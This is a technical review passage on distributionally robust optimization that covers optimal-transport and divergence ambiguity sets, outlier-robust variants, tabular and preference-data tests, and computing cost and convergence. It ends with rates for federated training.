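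Le and Malick assume that the data and the parameters are bounded and that the loss and the ground cost are continuous. The ground cost must also be finite, which excludes the infinite cost of changing a label that Sinha and colleagues use. The theorem also requires a positive "critical radius". For each model, moving the true data to the points where that model's loss is highest has an average cost, and the critical radius is the smallest such cost over all models. It is zero if any model has the same loss everywhere. Logistic regression with w = 0 is such a model because its loss is log 2 on every example. The class therefore has to exclude this model and those close to it. The simple argument above has the same difficulty near w = 0.

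The 1/√n rate is less favourable than it looks, for two reasons. First, the radius in this theorem limits the transport cost. If the cost is squared distance, a cost of α/√n corresponds to a distance of order n^(−1/4), and the bound on the extra worst-case loss shrinks at that slower rate. Second, although the rate no longer depends on the number of pixels, the constant α depends on the size of the network. It is at least 48 times the largest loss times a measure of complexity that grows with the square root of the number of parameters, and n must exceed 16α² divided by the square of the critical radius. If the largest loss and the critical radius are both 1 and the complexity is 1,000, as it might be for a million parameters, n must exceed about 37 billion.

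### Reweighting and transport under one budget

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the adversary reweight the training examples and then move them, with a single budget for both. For the KL version, the distance from the training distribution P_n to a distribution Q is

min over R of [KL(R, P_n) + OT(R, Q)],

where R is the reweighted training data. Under a multiplier λ, the worst-case loss is λ log of the average of exp(F_i/λ). Here F_i is the penalised worst-case loss of example i under transport alone. The adversary thus first finds the best alteration of each example and then weights the examples in proportion to exp(F_i/λ).

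In the digit example, cutting handwriting from 90% of the data to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51. Blurring all the house numbers, now half the data, adds a transport cost of 0.5. If KL and transport cost count equally, a radius of about 1 covers both changes, whereas transport alone needed a radius of 8 for the new mix. With a finite cost, a pure transport ball can reweight widely separated groups if its radius is large enough. Birrell and Ebrahimi say it cannot do so at all, which is true of the costs in standard adversarial training because they become infinite beyond a set distance.

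Adding this reweighting to existing adversarial training improved results against AutoAttack, a strong set of image attacks, by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. These tests use deliberately altered images, so they provide little evidence about changes in the proportions of domains.

*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) compares, at a fixed radius, the lowest worst-case loss around the sample with the lowest worst-case loss around the true distribution. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the probability that the sample value is too low by more than 0.012 plus a complexity term is at most 5%. The loss must be bounded and change at a limited rate with the input. The guarantees allow an infinite label cost, but the version with reweighting covers only classification.

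Reweighting also weakens the guarantee when a class is rare. It adds a term exp(−2n(p_y − p_0)²) to the failure probability for each class y, where p_y is the class's true share and p_0 is a threshold below it. For a class that makes up 1% of 10,000 examples, this term is at least 13.5% however low the threshold. With 50,000 examples and the same share, it can be close to zero.

### Sampling error and real shift

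A radius that shrinks as the sample size n grows is suitable when the training sample and the deployment data come from the same distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe three cases, based on work by Blanchet and Shapiro. If the radius shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), its effect becomes negligible relative to the sampling error. At that rate, it acts as a regulariser with an effect about the same size as the sampling error. If it shrinks more slowly, its effect outweighs the sampling error.

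If the deployment distribution is at distance s from the training distribution, and the sample is within r_n of the training distribution, then a radius of s + r_n is enough to contain the deployment distribution, by the triangle inequality. More data reduces r_n but not s. If s is 0.5, a developer with a billion examples still needs a radius of about 0.5 to be sure of containing it.

An operator can't estimate s from samples of the training distribution alone. Cross-validation on held-out training data tends to favour a radius that corrects only for sampling error, because those data haven't shifted. The operator has to estimate s from other evidence, such as the distance between last year's data and this year's, or between each hospital's data and the rest. Even then, the guarantee rests on the assumption that the next shift will be no larger than the past ones.

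The same distinction applies to domain weights, where the sampling part is much easier. If the operator estimates the prior weights from n traffic records, the expected squared L2 distance between the estimated and true weights is (1 − q_1² − … − q_K²)/n, which is less than 1/n. With 1,000 records, the typical L2 error is therefore at most 0.032 for any number of domains. With 10 domains, the average total variation is at most 0.05, and the average OT distance is at most 0.05 times the largest ground cost. None of these figures depends on the number of pixels. The domain losses also have sampling errors, but for a fixed model these shrink as 1/√n_k, where n_k is the number of examples from domain k. The remaining difference is real change in the mix, and the operator can at least look up how much the mix has moved from month to month.

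### How a poor ground cost wastes the budget

The adversary makes the changes that raise the loss most per unit of cost, and the ground cost alone sets the cost of each change. Suppose a linear model has parameters w = (1, 3), and the first input drifts in practice while the second never changes. Under a Euclidean cost, the adversary moves each example along w, so 90% of the squared length of the move lies along the second input. The penalty is τ√10 ≈ 3.2τ. If the cost of changing the second input were infinite, the penalty would be only τ. More than two-thirds of the Euclidean penalty therefore protects against a change that never happens, and this part of the penalty makes the trained model rely less on the more dependable input.

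This problem is severe with pixel distance. Suppose an image has a white stroke on a black background, one pixel wide and 20 pixels long. Shifting the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, which gives a Euclidean distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing a five-pixel bar, which may be enough to turn a 7 into a 1, gives a distance of only √5 ≈ 2.2. A ball large enough to let every image shift by one pixel therefore also lets the adversary turn 7s into 1s while keeping the label "7", so the model trains on mislabeled images.

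Liu and colleagues make this argument for Euclidean costs in general. Real data tend to lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, and the straight line between two examples leaves that surface, so the adversary creates examples that could not occur. Their 2022 geometric method approximates distance along the surface by letting weight move only between neighbouring examples.

In the regression test described earlier, Wasserstein DRO with an ordinary cost performed almost the same as average-loss training, with test errors within 0.002 of each other. A second simulation had 300 inputs, all generated from 10 underlying numbers. A misleading attribute agreed with the label in 85% of training examples, half of the first test set, and none of the second.

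| Method | Accuracy (%), attribute unrelated to label | Accuracy (%), attribute always opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 57.3 | 15.3 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 57.6 | 15.9 |
| KL | 65.4 | 34.0 |
| Chi-square | 73.4 | 64.4 |
| Geometric Wasserstein | 76.8 | 76.7 |

The minority pattern was already in the training data, so reweighting methods had an advantage here. On real data, Wasserstein DRO scored 33.5% on the coloured digits, against 11.6% for average-loss training, and 63.0% against 48.1% on the harder class of radar signals. The geometric method scored higher than Wasserstein DRO on both.

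Jo and colleagues measure distance between learned features. This distance can be small for an image and a copy shifted by one pixel if the network has learned features that barely change under such shifts. Taking the features from a separate, frozen network would keep their scale fixed during training, so the radius would keep the same meaning.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no ground cost. Its set contains the distributions under which no candidate model's expected loss exceeds its training average by more than the radius ε, subject to a limit on the spread of the data. The radius can shrink at about n^(−1/2) because it only has to cover errors in average losses. But each model's worst-case loss is then at most its training average plus ε. If the worst case reaches this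 limit for every model, it adds the same constant to every loss, and training selects the same model as it would by minimizing the average training loss. The approach is therefore better suited to certifying a loss under sampling error than to preparing a model for a particular shift.

### Estimating distances between domains

For an OT penalty on domain weights, the operator needs only the K × K matrix M. If M_ij is the Wasserstein distance between the data in domains i and j, the mixture bound applies, but that distance is again hard to estimate in high dimensions.

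Suppose each example has 100 independent features with a standard deviation of 1. Two random examples from the same domain are typically √200 ≈ 14.1 apart. If we draw two samples of 1,000 examples from that domain, even the best matching between them leaves an average distance of more than 10, although the true distance between the distributions is zero. If a second domain differs by a shift of length 2, an example from one domain is typically √204 ≈ 14.3 from an example in the other. The estimated distances to near and far domains are then almost equal, and the OT penalty turns into a total-variation penalty, which lacks the geometry that justifies the extra computation of optimal transport.

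A simple check is to split one domain at random and measure the distance between its halves. If the distances between domains are not clearly larger than this, they are mostly noise. With few domains, it may be better to compare them on a few features, or to use known facts such as the make of a scanner or the maturity of a market. Ground costs chosen this way are cruder, and the mixture bound no longer holds automatically, but they can preserve the ordering of near and far domains that the penalty depends on.

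### Outliers

A single corrupted example can distort a Wasserstein ball. If one of 1,000 examples is 10,000 units away from the rest, the training distribution is at distance 10 from the clean data at order 1, and at distance 316 at order 2. A ball large enough to contain the clean distribution would also let every ordinary example move by that much. Nietert and colleagues note that, in simple regression problems, outliers can make the excess risk of standard Wasserstein DRO infinite. (Excess risk is how much higher a model's true loss is than the lowest achievable one.)

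The outlier-robust distance of Nietert and colleagues ignores the fraction ε of the mass that contributes most to the transport cost. A ball defined by this distance also contains distributions with a fraction ε of their mass arbitrarily far away, so the adversary could add outliers of its own. They therefore restrict the set to distributions with a limited spread around a robust estimate of the mean.

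In the dual problem, the adversary discards the fraction ε of examples with the lowest penalised losses and averages over the rest. A corrupted example far from the other data incurs a large penalty, because moving it back has a high transport cost and leaving it in place uses up the allowed spread. It is therefore among the first examples the adversary drops, unless its loss grows faster than these penalties.

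If the clean data have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, the excess risk at order 1 is at most a constant times L(ρ + √(dε)). Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the best model's loss, ρ is the ordinary Wasserstein radius, d is the dimension of the data, and ε is the fraction of outliers. In general, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. With 10% outliers in 10 dimensions, √(dε) is 1. A linear regression loss depends on each example only through its error, a single number, so the bound for a refined version of the method has 1 in place of d, which reduces the term to 0.32.

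The experiments used linear regression with absolute loss and 10 to 100 examples. In 10% of the examples, the researchers multiplied the inputs by 8 and the targets by −64. The outlier-robust method had low excess risk when its assumed share of outliers was either correct or twice the true share. Matching the theoretical bound requires knowing the size of the ordinary perturbation and either the share of outliers or the spread of the clean data, each to within a constant factor. Overestimating these quantities is also safe, but it weakens the bound.

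*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to federated learning with a method called DOR-FL. Its distance includes a KL penalty for reweighting the data before transport. Removing a fraction ε of the examples gives a KL divergence of −log(1 − ε), however far away those examples are. For one example in 1,000, that is about 0.001, compared with a transport cost of 10 in the case above.

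With equal weight on the KL term, this is the distance that Birrell and Ebrahimi use to emphasise hard examples. The adversary maximises the loss, so it would give a badly fitted outlier more weight instead of removing it. DOR-FL counters this with a scoring function that subtracts a large amount from the loss of any suspicious example. DOR-FL's resilience to outliers therefore depends on prior knowledge of what an outlier looks like.

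The simulated test had three clients, with extreme values in 5% to 10% of each client's examples. The real-data test used the Adult income data, split by race into three clients. Its scoring function targeted people labeled as low income who had a capital gain above $20,000.

| Test accuracy (%) | Simulated clients | Adult income |
|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | Not reported | 83.1 |
| Free client weights | 61.5 | 81.7 |
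| Transport with fixed client weights | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Free client weights and transport | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| DOR-FL | 95.4 | 84.6 |

On the Adult data, average-loss training beat all three older robust methods by 1.4 to 6.4 points. DOR-FL beat average-loss training by 1.5 points, but only DOR-FL had the scoring function. The comparison did not include average-loss training with the flagged people removed, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

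### Tests on tabular data

Tabular data on people or patients from different places and years provide a harder test than simulated shifts, because nobody designed the shifts in them to suit a method. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023) examined natural shifts in five such datasets with 86,000 model configurations. The most common shift was a change in the relation between inputs and labels, for example when people with the same education and job earn more in one state than in another. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) cites benchmark evidence that chi-square, KL and Wasserstein methods are ineffective against real tabular shifts.

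The shape of the ambiguity sets suggests why. A Wasserstein ball with an infinite label cost keeps every label fixed, so the adversary can imitate such a shift only by altering people's recorded characteristics. Reweighting can change the relation between characteristics and labels, but it needs a large radius. Suppose 60% of one kind of worker have a high income in the training data, but only 30% do at deployment. If the data contain only such workers, the chi-square divergence is 0.3²/0.6 + 0.3²/0.4 = 0.375. A ball of that radius also lets the adversary raise the weight of any tenth of the data from 10% to 28%. The adversary will choose the tenth with the highest losses, which may be unrelated to the real shift.

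*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compares 19 methods, including several kinds of DRO, on 15 classification tasks. No method consistently beat tree-based baselines such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees. Robust methods could narrow the gap between accuracy on familiar and on shifted data, but this lowered accuracy on the familiar data. A narrower gap does not by itself make a model better. A model that falls from 82% to 79% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but is less accurate on both kinds of data.

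Part of the difference may come from the type of model, because many robust methods train neural networks, which are often weaker than tree ensembles on tabular data. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library that can also train LightGBM and XGBoost with robust objectives. Training the same tree ensemble with and without a robust objective would isolate the objective's effect. Until such tests show a gain, a well-tuned tree ensemble is the sensible default for tabular data, unless there is a specific reason to use a robust method, such as a known change in the mix of groups.

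### Preference data for language models

Language models learn people's preferences partly from pairs of responses in which a rater has marked the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs with the loss log(1 + exp(−βh)). Here h is the gap in log-probability between the better and worse responses under the trained model, minus the same gap under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. If the raters and the eventual users prefer different responses, the model learns the wrong preferences.

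*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) places either a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) or a KL ball (KLDPO) around the preference data, where each example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Neither method requires knowing which group a rater belongs to.

A KL ball can only reweight existing pairs, so if each pair occurs once, it cannot represent users who would reverse the rater's choice. A Wasserstein ball can represent them if the cost of changing a label is finite. As with classifiers, a finite cost also limits the model's confidence, which here discourages it from moving too far from the reference model on any one pair.

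The statistical guarantee covers a simplified policy, in which the log-probability of a response is linear in known features up to a normalising term. With n pairs, the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. The theory also assumes the data cover the feature space well enough. Xu and colleagues say the theory extends to smooth neural networks.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prompts from HelpSteer2. A reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences, and they evaluated the fine-tuned models on different reward objectives. They report that ordinary DPO deteriorated when the training and evaluation rewards differed and that both robust versions did better. This is evidence that the methods help with shifts between scoring rules, but not that they help when the users are a different group from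 the raters, because automatic scores replaced human judgements.

The ground cost is even harder to choose for text than for images, because inserting "not" into a response barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the transport cost in robust DPO may not match how people judge similarity, and that excessive caution can make the model less useful on average. Jian and Yang object that a single ball around all the preference data does not distinguish among a new mix of user groups, new prompts and new opinions about the same responses. Their method uses a separate set for each, though its group-level part brought little or no gain in the tests described earlier.

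## Computing time and convergence

A penalty on the domain weights adds arithmetic on K numbers to each training step. Moving the data points adds passes through the model for every example in the batch, which usually takes far longer.

### Updating K weights

With an L2 penalty, each update ends with a projection onto the simplex. The standard algorithm sorts the unprojected weights from largest to smallest and keeps a running total. For the r largest weights, the trial value of θ is (their total − 1)/r. The algorithm uses the largest r for which the r-th weight exceeds the trial θ. Sorting takes about K log₂ K comparisons, and the remaining steps take a few passes through the list.

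Under plain optimal transport, computing the best response takes K² comparisons, one for each pair of starting domain and destination. A hard radius also requires a search for the matching λ. Thirty bisection steps narrow the range of λ a billionfold and multiply the work by 30.

Qian and colleagues move the weights by small gradient steps instead, so they need the derivative of the OT penalty at the current weights p. They compute it by Sinkhorn iteration. Let G_ij = exp(−M_ij/ε). The entropic transport plan has the form a_i G_ij b_j, and the iteration alternates between two rescalings:

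a_i = q_i / (sum over j of G_ij b_j), then b_j = p_j / (sum over i of a_i G_ij).

In each iteration, the first update makes the weight leaving domain i equal q_i, and the second makes the weight arriving at domain j equal p_j. Each iteration multiplies a K × K matrix by a vector twice, so it takes about 2K² multiplications. Once the iterations converge, ε log b_j is entry j of the gradient, up to a constant that has no effect.

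| Computation | Operations | K = 20 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 projection | K log₂ K | 86 | 133,000 |
| OT best response | K² | 400 | 100 million |
| One Sinkhorn iteration | 2K² | 800 | 200 million |
| 100 Sinkhorn iterations | 200K² | 80,000 | 20 billion |

Sinkhorn iteration generally needs more rounds as ε falls, but a small ε also keeps the weights from drifting away from the prior. The explicit formula for the entropic weights leaves p free and only has to match q, so it needs no iteration, just about K² exponentials. However, it responds fully to every noisy mini-batch loss, whereas a gradient step moves the weights only part of the way. Using a running average of the domain losses in the formula would reduce the noise.

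### Why the measured times were the same

On the pet photographs, Qian and colleagues found almost the same running time for the L2 penalty, the OT penalty and fixed equal weights. M has only four entries with two domains, but the running times should also be close with 20, because computing the network's gradients takes nearly all the time. ResNet18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications to process one image of standard size and roughly three times as many to train on it, so a training step on a batch of 200 images takes about a trillion. A hundred Sinkhorn iterations with K = 20 add less than a ten-millionth of that.

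How the method measures the domain losses made a bigger difference to computing time. The 2017 method of Chen, Lucier, Singer and Syrgkanis goes through the whole data set after every 100 training steps to update its weights. It took nearly three times as long for the same 5,000 steps.

With 10,000 domains and the same network and batch size, 100 Sinkhorn iterations would still add only about 2% to the computing time. But the algorithm draws examples from every domain at every step, so each batch would need at least 10,000 images, 50 times as many as before. As the number of domains grows, sampling therefore becomes a problem for a large network long before computing the penalty does.

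When the model is small, the OT best response can need more operations than the gradients. Suppose logistic regression with 1,000 inputs trains on one example from each of 10,000 domains. The gradients take about 20 million multiplications, and the L2 projection adds less than 1% to this. The OT best response needs 100 million comparisons, and the matrix M occupies 400 megabytes in single precision. Letting weight move from each domain only to its 20 nearest neighbours would reduce the comparisons to 200,000, but it would also remove some shifts from the ambiguity set.

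### The cost of estimating M

The operator also has to fill in the matrix, usually once before training. K domains form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for K = 20 and about 50 million for K = 10,000.

Suppose the operator takes 1,000 images from each domain and describes each by 500 features from ResNet18. For one pair of domains, computing the distances between images takes about 500 million multiplications, and 100 Sinkhorn iterations take 200 million more. With 20 domains, all the pairs together take about an eighth of the arithmetic in one training step. Extracting the features takes about as long as 33 training steps, which is still negligible.

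With 10,000 domains, extracting the features would take as much computation as about 17,000 training steps, and computing the pairwise distances would take as much as another 32,000. Estimating M would therefore take about ten times as much computation as a 5,000-step training run. Comparing only the average features of each domain would reduce the distance step to almost no computation. If the features come from the network being trained, M also goes out of date as training changes them.

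### Convergence with penalised weights

Computing time depends on the number of training steps as well as the time per step. For a non-convex model such as a neural network, the convergence theorems bound the average squared length of the loss gradient over T steps. The gradient is zero at any stationary point, so these theorems do not guarantee the best parameters.

Let η_w be the step size for the model and η_p the step size for the adversary. Without constants, the bound for the model in Qian and colleagues' analysis is

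1/(η_w T) + η_p/η_w + η_w,

and the adversary falls short of the best fixed weights by at most 1/(η_p T) + η_p. The term η_p/η_w appears because every change in the weights also changes the loss that the model is minimising. Setting η_w = T^(−1/3) and η_p = T^(−2/3) makes both bounds shrink as T^(−1/3). A faster adversary, with η_p = T^(−1/2) and η_w = T^(−1/4), improves its own rate to T^(−1/2) but worsens the model's to T^(−1/4).

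The L2 penalty improves both rates because it makes the adversary's objective strongly concave with constant λ. The adversary can then start with large steps and shrink them as 1/(λt) at step t. These steps add up to only about (log T)/λ, so the weights soon settle and the model has a steadier target. The adversary's shortfall falls to (log T)/T and the model's bound to √(log T / T). (The paper's introduction misprints the second rate as √(log T)/T.)

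| Adversary, with a non-convex model | Rate for the model | Steps until the rate reaches 0.01, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, or plain OT | T^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |
| L2 penalty, gradient steps | √(log T / T) | About 117,000 |
| Near-exact best response at every step | T^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

The L2 theorem also has an error in its constants. The printed leading term grows with √λ, but substituting the step sizes into the proof gives a term proportional to 1/√λ. The second scaling makes more sense because a stronger penalty should make the adversary easier to follow. The bound also includes the largest possible length of the adversary's gradient, which grows with λ, so an intermediate λ gives the tightest guarantee.

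The first adversarial steps can be too large when λ is small. Qian and colleagues therefore replace the step size 1/(λt) with 1/(λ(t + c)) and derive the best constant c. For a million steps, λ = 1 and a gradient bound of 100, the best c is about 5,000, which lowers the bound on the adversary's total shortfall from 74,000 to 36,500.

The L2 theorem does not apply to plain optimal transport, because the OT distance is piecewise linear in p and therefore not strongly convex. Entropic OT is strongly convex with constant λε, and Qian and colleagues note that a similar analysis covers other strongly convex penalties. But if ε = 0.01, replacing λ with λε in the 1/√λ term makes the bound ten times larger, so the same guarantee needs roughly 100 times as many steps. The analysis also assumes that the adversary's gradient is bounded, but the entropic gradient is unbounded as a domain's weight approaches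 zero, so an implementation would need a small minimum weight for each domain.

The rate in the last row of the table requires a near-exact best response. Computing one needs accurate losses for all domains, which may mean a pass through all the data at every step. The proof also assumes that the worst-case loss is smooth in the model's parameters. This is reasonable with L2 or entropic OT, whose weights change continuously. With Group DRO or plain OT, the loss has kinks where the weights jump, so the proof does not establish the rate for these methods.

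For convex losses, plain Group DRO already converges at a rate of 1/√T. Its bound includes a factor of √(log K), where K is the number of domains, and going from 20 to 10,000 domains raises that factor by only 75%. However, the bound also includes the Euclidean norm of the vector of domain losses, which can grow as √K.

The convergence rates are upper bounds, and the experiments do not compare how many steps L2 and OT need to reach the same loss. With a few domains and a large network, the faster L2 rate is a modest reason to prefer L2, and the operation counts hardly matter.

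### Moving the data points

Each gradient-ascent step used to alter an example requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as long as an ordinary training pass. With m ascent steps, training therefore takes about m + 1 times as long, which fits the 5- to 10-fold slowdown that Sinha and colleagues reported. Konti and colleagues' 100-step search multiplies the gradient computations by about 100, which is feasible for a small network on census data. Jo and colleagues' method takes one ascent step on the features entering the last layer, so it avoids an extra pass through the rest of the network.

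A large multiplier reduces the number of ascent steps. Suppose the ground cost is half the squared distance and the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L. Ascent with step size 1/λ then repeatedly replaces the altered example z' with

z + (gradient of the loss at z')/λ,

where z is the original example. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to the worst case by at most L/λ. If λ = 2L, seven steps reduce the error more than a hundredfold. If λ = 1.1L, the same reduction can take 49 steps. Below L, the argument fails.

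The computation can be hard even for simple models. When the loss is convex in the data, finding the worst case for one example is NP-hard in general (Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann, 2026, *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). Moving the example further out can increase the loss, but it also increases the transport penalty, so there can be many local maxima. Without the penalty, the worst point in a box of possible input values is at a corner, and a box with 20 input variables has more than a million corners.

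Wang and colleagues list four tractable cases of Wasserstein DRO. In one, there are only finitely many possible data points, which is also why transport between K domains is easy. The other three cover losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, generalised linear models on unbounded data, and problems where the penalised loss is strongly concave. Restricting the inputs to a grid makes any problem finite, but a grid with ten levels for each of ten inputs already has ten billion points.

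### Exact reformulations and faster solvers

For a loss that is the maximum of J concave pieces, duality turns the worst case into one convex programme, with a separate block of variables for each combination of example and piece. General-purpose solvers can solve this programme accurately, but its size grows quickly. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) uses quadratic pieces, for which the solver needs memory proportional to nJd², where n is the number of examples and d the number of inputs. With n = 500, J = 3 and d = 500, that is 375 million numbers, or 3 gigabytes before the solver starts calculating.

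The method divides the allowed amount of transport among the examples. For a given penalty λ per unit of transport, it computes each example's share separately, so these computations can run in parallel. It then adjusts λ until the shares add up to the radius. Computing time grows in proportion to n and to J².

On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the commercial solver MOSEK was about as fast as the new method for ten examples with 500 inputs. With 500 examples, MOSEK ran out of memory and Gurobi, another commercial solver, took more than ten minutes, while the new method finished. When MOSEK finished, its answer differed from the new method's by about one part in 100,000.

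The method trains a model by alternating between computing the worst case and taking a gradient step. It needs a number of iterations proportional to 1/ζ² to come within ζ of the optimum. In the largest training test, with 100 examples and 100 inputs, 50 iterations took 160 seconds. Compressing the resulting worst-case distribution to a small number of points took another 334 seconds, or 0.29 seconds with a slightly less accurate linear approximation. The theory requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, so it does not cover deep networks.

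*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026), by the same researchers, adapts the method to data that arrive one observation at a time. After each observation, the algorithm computes one worst case and takes one gradient step. In an inventory problem with 10,000 observations, this took 0.0225 seconds in total, compared with 0.5865 seconds for repeatedly solving the whole problem. But demand was a single number with five possible values, which kept each worst-case computation small. Convergence also slows as the dimension d of the data grows. For the order-2 distance and d above 4, the convergence bound after T observations shrinks as T^(−1/d), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it with ten-dimensional data takes about 1,000 times as many observations.

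### Tuning the radius

Choosing the radius by cross-validation with five folds and 31 candidate radii requires solving the problem 155 times. Meng and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing only two kinds of solution: the ordinary one, which ignores shifts, and the fully robust one, which minimises the loss at the worst possible data point. They then test points on the straight line between the two. The fully robust solution does not depend on the sample, so it needs to be computed only once for all five folds.

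In an inventory problem with shifted test data, this shortcut achieved 85–110% of Wasserstein DRO's median improvement over average-loss optimisation and ran about 1,000 times faster. In an appointment-scheduling problem, it achieved 45–70% of the improvement and ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. With 20 products, the exact inventory formulation used up 64 gigabytes of memory because its loss has 2²⁰ pieces, just over a million.

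The shortcut relies on a convex set of decisions and a loss that is convex in the decision. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can give a worse network than either, so these speed-ups may not apply to deep learning.

### Sinkhorn DRO

Wang and colleagues' Sinkhorn DRO replaces the search for a single worst point with an average over random ones. For each example z, it draws altered versions z' with probability proportional to exp(−c(z, z')/ε), which for squared distance means adding Gaussian noise. The penalised worst-case loss becomes, up to a constant,

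λε log of the average of exp(ℓ(z')/(λε)).

This removes the need for concavity in the data. It does not use Sinkhorn iteration, because that method computes the distance between two given distributions, and here the adversary's distribution is unknown.

The logarithm of a sample average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. If the exponential is equally likely to be 1 or 9, the logarithm of its average is log 5 ≈ 1.61, but estimates from single draws average only 1.10. More draws reduce the bias, but each one takes another forward pass through the model. Wang and colleagues balance bias against variance and reach an error of δ with about δ^(−2) samples, up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches average-loss training.

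The constants can still be large when λε is small. If a rare altered example has a loss 1 higher than the rest and λε = 0.1, its exponential is about 22,000 times as large, so a sample that misses it gives a distorted estimate. Sinkhorn DRO also has two parameters to tune, and Meng and colleagues tried 308 combinations in each of five folds for the inventory problem. Their shortcut was about 1,000 times faster than Sinkhorn DRO as well.

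### Timings from a software library

The Python library *DRO*, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025, gives a rough idea of how long it takes to fit models that allow an exact solution. It replaces thousands of separately written constraints with matrix operations and uses approximations for some large problems. The table shows average times for 10,000 examples.

| Method | Basic implementation (seconds) | Library (seconds) |
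|---|---|---|
| KL | 32.2 | 2.3 |
| Total variation | 44.7 | 0.9 |
| OT with moment constraints | 351 | 11.4 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | 9,977 | 141 |

All four methods act on individual examples, so the table does not compare penalties on domain weights, and it also omits plain Wasserstein DRO. Even after the improvements, the two transport methods took about 5 and 60 times as long as KL. The outlier-robust method became 71 times faster without any change to its ambiguity set, so the way a researcher writes the programme can affect computing time as much as the choice of distance. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the library offers only approximate methods.

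### Convergence in federated training

In federated learning, communication may take longer than computation. BiDRO-FedAvg, the two-level method tested on simulated markets, lets clients take several training steps between exchanges with the server. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* proves that the gap between the method's loss and the optimum is of order T^(−3/8), plus a term for errors in the worst-case examples. The proof assumes a convex loss and transport multipliers large enough to make the inner problem strictly concave. This rate is not comparable with Qian and colleagues' T^(−1/3), which applies to the squared gradient of a non-convex model.

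The theorem sets the number of local steps per round to about T^(1/8). With T = 65,536, clients take four steps per round and communicate in 16,384 rounds, and the convergence rate T^(−3/8), ignoring constants, is 1/64. If they communicated after every step, the rate would approach T^(−1/2), which reaches 1/64 after 4,096 rounds. Local steps therefore reduce communication for a fixed number of training steps, but the bound does not show that they reduce it for a fixed accuracy.
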